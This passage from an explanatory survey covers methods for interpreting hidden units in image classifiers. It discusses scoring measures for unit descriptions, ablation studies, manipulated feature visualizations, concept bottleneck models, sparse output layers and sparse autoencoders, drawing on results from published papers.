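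Perhaps the most common test is to show people a unit's top images and ask whether the description fits them. A description that is too general can get a perfect score, because the test doesn't check whether other images that fit the description also activate the unit. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tries to prevent such descriptions. It finds images that resemble the unit's top images but activate it only weakly, then uses a vision-language model to identify what is present in the first group and missing from the second. If a unit responds to long-haired dogs, the second group might contain short-haired dogs, so "dog" would not describe the difference.

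Other tests have the opposite weakness because they don't penalize a description for leaving out some of what the unit responds to. CoSy, which Kopf and others introduced in 2024, has an image generator draw pictures from the description and checks whether they activate the unit more than ordinary images do. This is useful for things that rarely appear in existing photographs. But if a unit's average activation were 10 for apples, 10 for sports and 1 for ordinary images, generated apples would activate it 9 points more than ordinary images, so "apple" would score as well as "apple or sports".

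In 2022, Hernandez and others introduced MILAN, a captioning program trained to describe units using people's descriptions of the units' top images. Its developers tested it mainly by comparing its descriptions with ones people wrote. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this assumes each unit has one correct description, which is doubtful for units that respond to several things or to a pattern with no name. People who see only the top images can also miss the same things as the program, and their shared mistake would count as a success.

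### Testing the tests

Oikarinen and colleagues propose two checks for any measure that scores descriptions of a unit. Both start with a good description. The first randomly removes half of the images that fit it, which makes the description too narrow. The second adds random images until twice as many fit, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give both altered descriptions a lower score. The researchers ran these checks on output units and hidden units, in vision and language models.

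Five of 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the closely related F1-score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The common test with top images measures the share of images activating the unit that fit the description, and this share never fell when the description became too broad.

Most of the failures, like the trouble with Monarchs, happen because the things units respond to are rare. If a unit is active for 10 out of 10,000 images, a description that fits exactly those 10 predicts every image correctly. A description that also fits another 10 images is still right 99.9% of the time, but its overlap falls from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy barely changes because the unit is inactive for almost all of the images.

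The choice of test images also matters. Correlation passed when the researchers drew images at random, but it often failed to detect descriptions that were too broad when they took half of the images from those that activated the unit most strongly, a common way to save effort. The images used to test a description should also differ from those used to produce it. Otherwise, descriptions that fit only the original set will score well.

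A further experiment used units with known meanings, such as output units, to test whether each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. The share of images activating the unit that fit the description scored 0.67.

A good measure can still give a low score to a unit that people could describe another way. For example, Bağcı and colleagues found low correlations for single concepts in DINOv2, which could mean that the units respond to several things or that the list of concepts lacks the right ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have done little work on concepts that matter to a network but don't match any human category.

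### Descriptions with several meanings

A mixed unit can be described with more than one concept, and *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes two methods for doing this. Compositional Explanations combines concepts with logical words, as in "cat OR dog". Linear Explanations gives each concept a weight, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat". These weights also predict that dogs will activate the unit more than cats.

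In the six-image example, "cat or dog" and "pet" both have an overlap of 1 with the unit. They make the same predictions, so no test based on activations could distinguish them. As with "restaurant", the unit seems to have one meaning only because a single word covers both animals. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a real unit that responds to airplanes and airports. These could be two concepts or one, "aviation". The paper counts another unit, which responds to doughnuts and carrots, as having several meanings, although someone might call both "food".

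A longer description can also fit better just because it is longer. Enough concepts joined by "or" can describe almost any set of top images, including a random one. For unit 22, "turtle or diver or bell or truck" would fit many of the photographs that suggested it. A more useful test is to compare how well that description and "round outline" predict the unit's response to new photographs, such as those of clocks and dinner plates.

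According to Oikarinen and colleagues, when a unit responds to several concepts, a description that names only one of them is too narrow. Measures that can't detect overly narrow descriptions are therefore particularly unsuitable for these units, which are the hardest to interpret.

### Removing a unit

A description may predict a unit's activations perfectly and still not explain what the unit contributes to the classification. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore adds the condition that, for a unit to stand for a concept, changing its activation should also shift the network's output towards or away from that concept. Researchers usually test this by ablation, setting the unit's activation to zero and measuring how much worse the network performs.

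In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units from three networks: a small fully connected one trained on handwritten digits, a convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They measured each unit's class selectivity with essentially the same formula as CCMAS and compared it with the damage from removing that unit.

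Highly selective units were no more important than others. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage, though this was mostly due to layers near the image. Morcos and colleagues conclude that activation maximization and other methods that focus on single units may be misleading.

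In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They removed conv5 unit 115, which responds to beds, from an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and for "bedroom" by 15.

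The two results are compatible. A unit can be essential for recognizing youth hostels and hardly affect overall accuracy, because with 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

More than half of the conv5 units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed individually. Picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit exaggerates the damage, because a few more photographs in some classes will be misclassified by chance. But when Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the layer, accuracy on the worst class fell less than when they removed single units. Removing the ten units that mattered most for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40% on average, while removing ten random units made almost no difference.

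Researchers also tested whether a description of a unit could predict the effect of removing it. A simple program used how well each unit matched 1,198 labelled concepts to predict which class its removal would harm most. The program was right for 38.7% of the units in networks it had not seen before, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. This is strong evidence that the concepts describe something the network uses. The test is also better than prediction or removal alone, because a description that merely fits the images that activate the unit most would not be expected to predict the harm.

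### Training networks without selective units

Ablation can miss an important unit if others do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing how selective all the units became during training. They used the loss

loss = cross-entropy − α × average selectivity

If α is −2 and the average selectivity is 0.3, the second term adds 0.6 to the loss, so training favours less selective units. When α is positive, training favours more selective units.

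In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering class selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing average selectivity to less than half its normal level did not lower accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. A check for whether selectivity had just moved from single units to combinations of units suggested that it had declined there too.

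An image classifier therefore doesn't need units that favour single classes, but it may still need units that detect describable features. A wheel detector, for example, would be easy to name even though it would respond to many kinds of vehicle and so have low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not features.

These three studies barely touch the layers that are hardest to interpret.

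| Study | Hidden units it changed |
|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | fully connected units in a small digit network; convolutional filters in two larger networks |
| Zhou and colleagues | convolutional filters in AlexNet and ResNet-18 |
| Leavitt and Morcos | convolutional filters in ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and a network similar to VGG-16 |

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units matter to most classes, some to only a few and some to none. But removing single units from AlexNet's fc6 or fc7 would probably reveal little, because dropout already trained the network to cope with missing units. Morcos and colleagues found that digit networks trained with dropout lost very little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share dropped during training. A better test for these layers would be to remove groups of units with the same proposed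 description and measure the accuracy lost in each class.

Zhou and colleagues also found some evidence that dropout makes units harder to interpret. They trained a version of AlexNet with dropout in conv5 as well as in fc6 and fc7. Removing a single conv5 unit then reduced accuracy on any one class much less, and Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable units in the layer. If dropout has the same effect in fc6 and fc7, it may partly explain why their units are hard to name. But the researchers didn't test those layers, and the new network was 2% less accurate.

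### Pictures that mislead

A synthesized picture can be completely wrong about what a unit responds to, even though it seems to be safer evidence than a name because it comes from the network itself. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered a GoogLeNet so that the synthesized picture for a unit that responds to feathers showed a doughnut, while the unit's response to photographs hardly changed.

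Their circuit combines the original feather unit, F, with a doughnut unit, D, and a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesized images. With a very large constant k, it calculates

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and the new unit A has the same activation as F. During activation maximization, E is 0, so C is zero and A has the same activation as D. The search therefore changes the pixels to increase D and ends with an image of a doughnut. The classifier's task is easy because the search starts from random noise and every image along the way looks different from a photograph.

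The researchers used this method to rearrange the pictures for the whole output layer, and a modified version made units produce the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needed no classifier, relies on the fact that synthesized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added units that are inactive at normal levels of activation and dominate at higher ones. In one ResNet-50 layer, the pictures for all 512 units were then nearly identical, and accuracy didn't change.

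Nobody built such a circuit into AlexNet, but the demonstration shows that a unit's behaviour on synthesized images can be independent of its behaviour on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore checked whether something similar happens in ordinary networks. If a picture synthesized for the "cat" unit is a good guide to how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They took the similarity between activations for photographs of the same class as an upper limit, and also compared photographs of different classes. They report that the network processes synthesized images largely along different paths from photographs.

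The pictures still have some use, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. A synthesized image shows something that strongly excites the unit, but it may not show why the unit responds to ordinary photographs, even if the image is made to look more natural. The researchers also prove that one can rely on such images in general only if one already knows a good deal about the network.

For unit 22, searches from several starting images produced the goggled turtle, but every search used synthesized images, so the turtle may still activate the unit through different conv5 outputs than real photographs do. A direct check would be to compare the conv5 outputs that contribute to the unit's activation in each case. If they are mostly different, the turtle picture is poor evidence for what the unit detects in photographs.

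## Can hidden layers be made easier to read?

All of these tests use the hidden layer as it is after training. Researchers can also change the network to make its hidden units easier to interpret, or translate a layer's activations into a more readable form without changing the network. Each of the main methods addresses one of three suspected causes: hidden units have no labelled target, each unit affects a very large number of classes, and features may be spread over many units.

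### Giving hidden units a label

A radiologist who grades arthritis from a knee X-ray looks for signs such as bone spurs or a narrow gap between the bones. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resize one hidden layer of a network so that it has one unit per sign, or concept, and train each unit on labels that people supplied for that concept. The later layers compute the final answer from the outputs of these units alone.

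A concept unit is fully connected, like a unit in fc7, but it also has a target. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train it:

- **Independent.** One part of the network learns to predict the concepts from the image. The other part learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential.** The part that predicts concepts is trained first, and the other part then learns from its predictions.
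- **Joint.** Both parts learn together, with the loss L = L_answer + λ L_concepts, where λ sets how much the concept labels matter.

The tests used 36,369 knee X-rays labelled with ten concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. The arthritis column gives the root mean square error on a four-level scale.

| Training | Arthritis grade error | Bird species error | Bird attribute error |
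|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The concept units did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but they reduced it by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points on the birds. For the ordinary network, the last column shows how well linear classifiers could recover the attributes from its activations after training. Their error is almost three times that of the concept units, so training on the attribute labels changes what the network learns rather than just naming directions it would have learned anyway.

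Concept units can also be edited. If the network has misclassified a flaw in the X-ray as a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that unit's value and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues report that such corrections improve accuracy considerably. They also trained a network to predict attributes alongside the species, without basing the species prediction on them. Its error rate was 16.2%, lower than the ordinary network's, but editing its attribute predictions doesn't change its species prediction.

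Labelling every photograph with 112 attributes is a lot of work. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a method by Oikarinen and others that reduces this work by using a model such as CLIP to help generate concepts. A language model can also propose attributes for each class, and CLIP can then score how well each one fits a photograph. Those scores replace the human labels, so the concept units learn any systematic mistakes in them.

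### What else a concept unit can carry

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is that a unit can carry information beyond its label, a problem called leakage. Suppose the "black wings" unit outputs 0.9 for crows and 0.7 for blackbirds. Both outputs correctly mean "yes", but the next layer can use the difference to tell the two species apart, which someone relying on the unit's name would miss.

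Joint training makes leakage easy. Let ℓ_j be a concept unit's score, q_j the probability calculated from it, and c_j the label, which is 1 or 0. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, and with the answer calculated from the scores by a single layer, the training signal is

∂L/∂ℓ_j = λ(q_j − c_j) + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_kj

The first term has the same form as the error at an output unit, and the second is the signal that trains an ordinary hidden unit. For the birds, Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01, so the first term cannot exceed 0.01 in magnitude. In the earlier four-class example, the second term was −0.20 for a husky. The label still has an effect because it pushes in the same direction for every photograph with the attribute, but other influences can still strongly affect what the unit learns.

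The bird results fit this explanation. Sequential training also passes on graded scores, yet its species error is about the same as with independent training. Species error falls only with joint training, where mistakes about the species can change the concept units. Joint training also has the lowest attribute error, so checking the accuracy of the units' yes-or-no predictions wouldn't reveal the extra information.

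*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied methods for interpreting trained networks to concept units and found that the units didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. The bird labels may encourage this. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, so a crow counts as having black wings even if its wings aren't visible. A unit can therefore predict "black wings" by recognizing crows from their beaks. This shortcut wouldn't work as well for the X-rays, where patients with the same grade can have different signs.

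Independent training is a partial remedy, because the part that predicts the answer is trained only on true concept labels and so never learns to use the extra information. For the birds, accuracy is about four percentage points lower than with joint training. Successful edits are evidence that a unit affects the answer in the way its name suggests, but they don't show what in the image activates it. The layers before the concept units also remain unlabelled. If 112 concept units replaced AlexNet's fc7, fc6 could still be as hard to interpret as it is now.

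### Fewer connections to the classes

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer, each with a weight to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep all the hidden units of a trained network and replace only the output layer. They train the new one with a penalty called the elastic net, which adds to the loss

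λ[(1 − α) ½ Σ w² + α Σ |w|]

where the sums run over the weights and α is close to 1, so most of the penalty comes from their absolute values. This sets many weights to exactly zero, which a penalty on squares doesn't do. For example, take a single weight with the loss ½(w − a)², so that its best value without a penalty is a. Adding 0.5|w| changes the best value from 2 to 1.5 and from 0.3 to 0. Adding 0.25w² instead changes 2 to 1.33 and 0.3 to 0.2. The absolute value removes the small weight, while the square only shrinks it. The elastic net keeps a small squared term because it makes similar units enter the layer together, so that the choice between them isn't arbitrary.

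Wong and colleagues train a series of output layers with weaker and weaker penalties. Among the layers whose accuracy is within 5% of the best, they choose the one with the fewest connections. An ImageNet class then uses about 20 hidden units instead of 2,048, and accuracy falls from 74.0% to 72.2%. Unlike general pruning, this method removes only the weights that lead directly to the classes. On average, a hidden unit keeps about ten of its 1,000 outgoing weights (20 × 1,000 / 2,048), few enough for a person to read.

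The researchers also measured accuracy when each class could use only its ten largest weights, or everything except those ten.

| Output layer | All weights | Ten largest only | Without the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

In the original layer, studying the ten largest weights would give a poor idea of how the network recognizes a class, because the network still does fairly well without them. In the sparse layer, the ten largest weights account for most of the network's accuracy.

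Wong and colleagues tested whether people understand the sparse version better. They showed paid workers synthesized images for five units that contribute to an unnamed class, along with the units' weights. The workers then chose which of three photographs the network would give the highest probability for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The network was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to its input, like the one Singla and Feizi studied. Its sparse output layer used about 39 units per class.

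However, both versions have the same hidden units, so the improvement doesn't mean that single units became easier to interpret. The five units were a random sample of those with a substantial weight for the class. Five units out of 39 will usually reveal more about a class than five from a much longer list, even if all the units are equally clear.

The sparse layer does seem to favour clearer units, though. In another test, on an ordinary ResNet-50, workers looked for a common pattern in images from two classes that share a unit, and they found one in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. Mistakes are also easier to trace. For about a quarter of the mistakes made by the network trained to resist altered inputs, setting one unit to zero corrected the answer. When workers saw the synthesized image for the unit most responsible for a mistake, they found its pattern in the photograph 71% of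 the time, compared with 17% for a random unit.

These hidden units are averaged convolutional filters, unlike those in fc6 and fc7. The same procedure would work for fc7, because its units feed directly into the output layer, but it would not address the connections between fc6 and fc7.

### Five features per class

Twenty units per class may still be too many for someone to follow a single decision. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) limits each class to five features, chosen from 50 in the whole layer. On four datasets of closely related classes, the model kept 97% to 100% of the accuracy of an ordinary network with 2,048 features, without using concept labels.

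Fifty features are enough to give each of 200 classes its own set of five, because there are more than 2.1 million such sets. But each feature would be used for 200 × 5 / 50 = 20 classes on average, or 10% of them. In the sparse ImageNet layer, each unit is used for about 1% of classes.

This is useful if the feature is "red head" and the 20 classes are birds with red heads. It is a problem if the feature responds to unrelated things, as in QPM, a later classifier with the same limit of five, where some features responded to both birds and cars. A person could follow each decision as a sum of five parts and still misunderstand what one of them represents.

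Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge in *Take 5* that having few features isn't enough if those features can't be interpreted. Splitting mixed features afterwards, as MonoQPM does, leaves more features to inspect, so the model loses some of its simplicity.

### Translating a layer with a sparse autoencoder

If a layer stores features along overlapping directions, changing the output layer won't separate them. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions without changing the classifier. It has two parts, an encoder that turns a layer's activations into a list of features, and a decoder that tries to reconstruct the activations from that list. If v is the list of activations, the simplest version calculates

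f = max(0, E(v − b))

v̂ = Df + b

where f is the list of features, E and D are tables of weights, and b is a list of constants. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimizes

‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second favours having few active features with small activations. Many newer versions replace the second term with a rule that keeps only the K most active features and sets the rest to zero.

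The layer with two units and three features shows how the penalty helps. Feature C, which has no unit of its own, produces the activations (0.7, 0.7). A decoder that has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) can reconstruct these activations perfectly from C alone, with an activation of 1, or from A and B, with 0.7 each. The penalty is λ for C alone and 1.4λ for A and B together, so training favours C.

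The same penalty can also lead the method to select the wrong features. When A and B occur together, they produce (1, 1). Reconstructing this from A and B incurs a penalty of 2λ, but using C alone, with an activation of 1.43, incurs only 1.43λ. The method therefore works best if features with overlapping directions rarely occur together.

### Are the new features clearer than the units?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) compared such features with the original units of a large version of CLIP, whose image network is a transformer. They scored each feature or unit by the average similarity between the images that activate it, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate it strongly. A separate image model rated the similarity of each pair. The table gives scores for CLIP's last layer and for an autoencoder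 with four times as many features as that layer has units.

| Model that rated similarity | Units, average | Features, average | Best unit | Best feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| A smaller CLIP | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The features score higher than the original units with both models, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on which model rates the images, and the average feature is far less uniform than the best one. In an autoencoder with no more features than the layer has units, about 90% of the features still scored better than the original units. So sparse activity seems to help even without additional features.

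The original units' scores are suspiciously close, with the best and worst both rounding to 0.01 when similarity is measured with DINOv2. One likely reason is that these units, unlike those in fc6, can have negative activations. The score rescales each unit's activations from 0 to 1, which puts a typical image near the middle. If a typical image is at 0.5, a pair of them gets a quarter of the weight of a pair at 1, but there are vastly more typical pairs. The score then mostly measures how similar two random photographs are. A sparse feature is at zero for most images, so those images hardly count. This difference would put the original units at a disadvantage even if their top images were all alike.

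People's judgements support the score as a rough guide. Pach and colleagues showed 71 people the top 16 images for two units or features at a time and asked which set looked more similar and focused. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were close and 94% when they were furthest apart. The published results are grouped only by difference in score, so they don't show how often people preferred a sparse feature to an original unit.

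Changing a feature can also change what a larger system does. When the researchers strengthened a "pencil" feature in the image network of LLaVA, a program that answers questions about pictures, a love poem LLaVA was writing became a poem about pencils. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that explanations of vision models should allow controlled tests like this. Such tests show whether a feature has the expected effect, which similar-looking images alone can't establish.

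In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network also called GoogLeNet, and showed features next to the most similar units. As the title suggests, the autoencoders were meant to find curve detectors that earlier searches through single units had missed. On DINOv2, though, splitting the units themselves with DUNE gave more uniform top images than the best sparse autoencoder.

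Similarity scores may not be a good measure of interpretability, however. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested six common measures for sparse autoencoders, including the one by Pach and colleagues. They compared these measures with a score for how well a language model could describe a feature from some images and then predict its activity in others. The six measures agreed neither with this score nor with one another. Chiaburu and colleagues consider the published evidence inconclusive on whether sparse autoencoder features are more interpretable than units.

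*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders for four layers of CLIP with ones with random weights. Some trained features in two of the layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference from the random versions wasn't always sharp. Although the comparison relied on looking at examples, it is a useful warning, because a few clear features are easy to find among thousands.

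### What the reconstruction misses

The features describe only the part of the activations that the decoder can reconstruct. In Pach and colleagues' sparsity experiments, the autoencoders accounted for 31.3% of the variation in CLIP's activations with one active feature per image, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50. Fewer active features gave more uniform top images, so there is a trade-off between clear features and complete reconstruction.

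The missing third may or may not matter for classification. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained linear classifiers for 100 ImageNet classes on both the original activations and the sparse features of three image models. Nearly all the classifiers were more than 90% accurate for DINOv3 and BLIP, and most were above 85% for CLIP, so most of the information about these classes survives in the sparse features.

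*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that, for autoencoders with very few active features, a classifier was more accurate when it used the encoder's weighted sums before the activation function. Setting most features to zero makes the list readable, but evidently also removes useful information. In AlexNet's output layer, most of the information about a picture was in the low scores, so discarding weak activations there would lose much of it.

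### Different features each time

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can produce different features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this difference can affect any later use of the features. A researcher who finds a "turtle" feature in one run may find nothing like it in the next, although the classifier hasn't changed.

For example, positive and negative combinations of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a layer can describe every point in a plane, but so can combinations of (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). If the data don't clearly favour one pair, the random starting weights may decide which one the network uses. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) makes a similar distinction in language models, where single features varied between runs but the regions they covered were more stable. More training didn't remove the variation. Features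 that didn't reappear could still have plausible explanations, so a convincing description isn't evidence that a feature is a fixed part of the network.

One proposed solution requires every direction in the decoder to be a mixture of real activations, which rules out many arbitrary choices. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) tested this on a language model and attributes the apparent improvement to how researchers initialized the runs and measured stability. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) changes the encoder instead. An ordinary encoder computes each feature with one weighted sum, while the new method searches for a good small set of features for each input separately. This made the features considerably more consistent in both vision and language models. But consistent features aren't necessarily interpretable, because the original units of a trained network are identical every time someone looks at them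 and are still hard to interpret.

None of these studies trained a sparse autoencoder on fc6 or fc7. Nothing about full connection prevents it, since Pach and colleagues also used a single list of activations per photograph. The features would have no activation maps, but the decoder would express the activation of unit 22 in fc6 as approximately

b_22 + Σ_i D_22,i f_i

where D_22,i is the unit's weight for feature i. Like grouping by contribution, this would help to show whether turtles, divers and trucks excite the unit for one shared reason or several. The answer would need to hold across several training runs.
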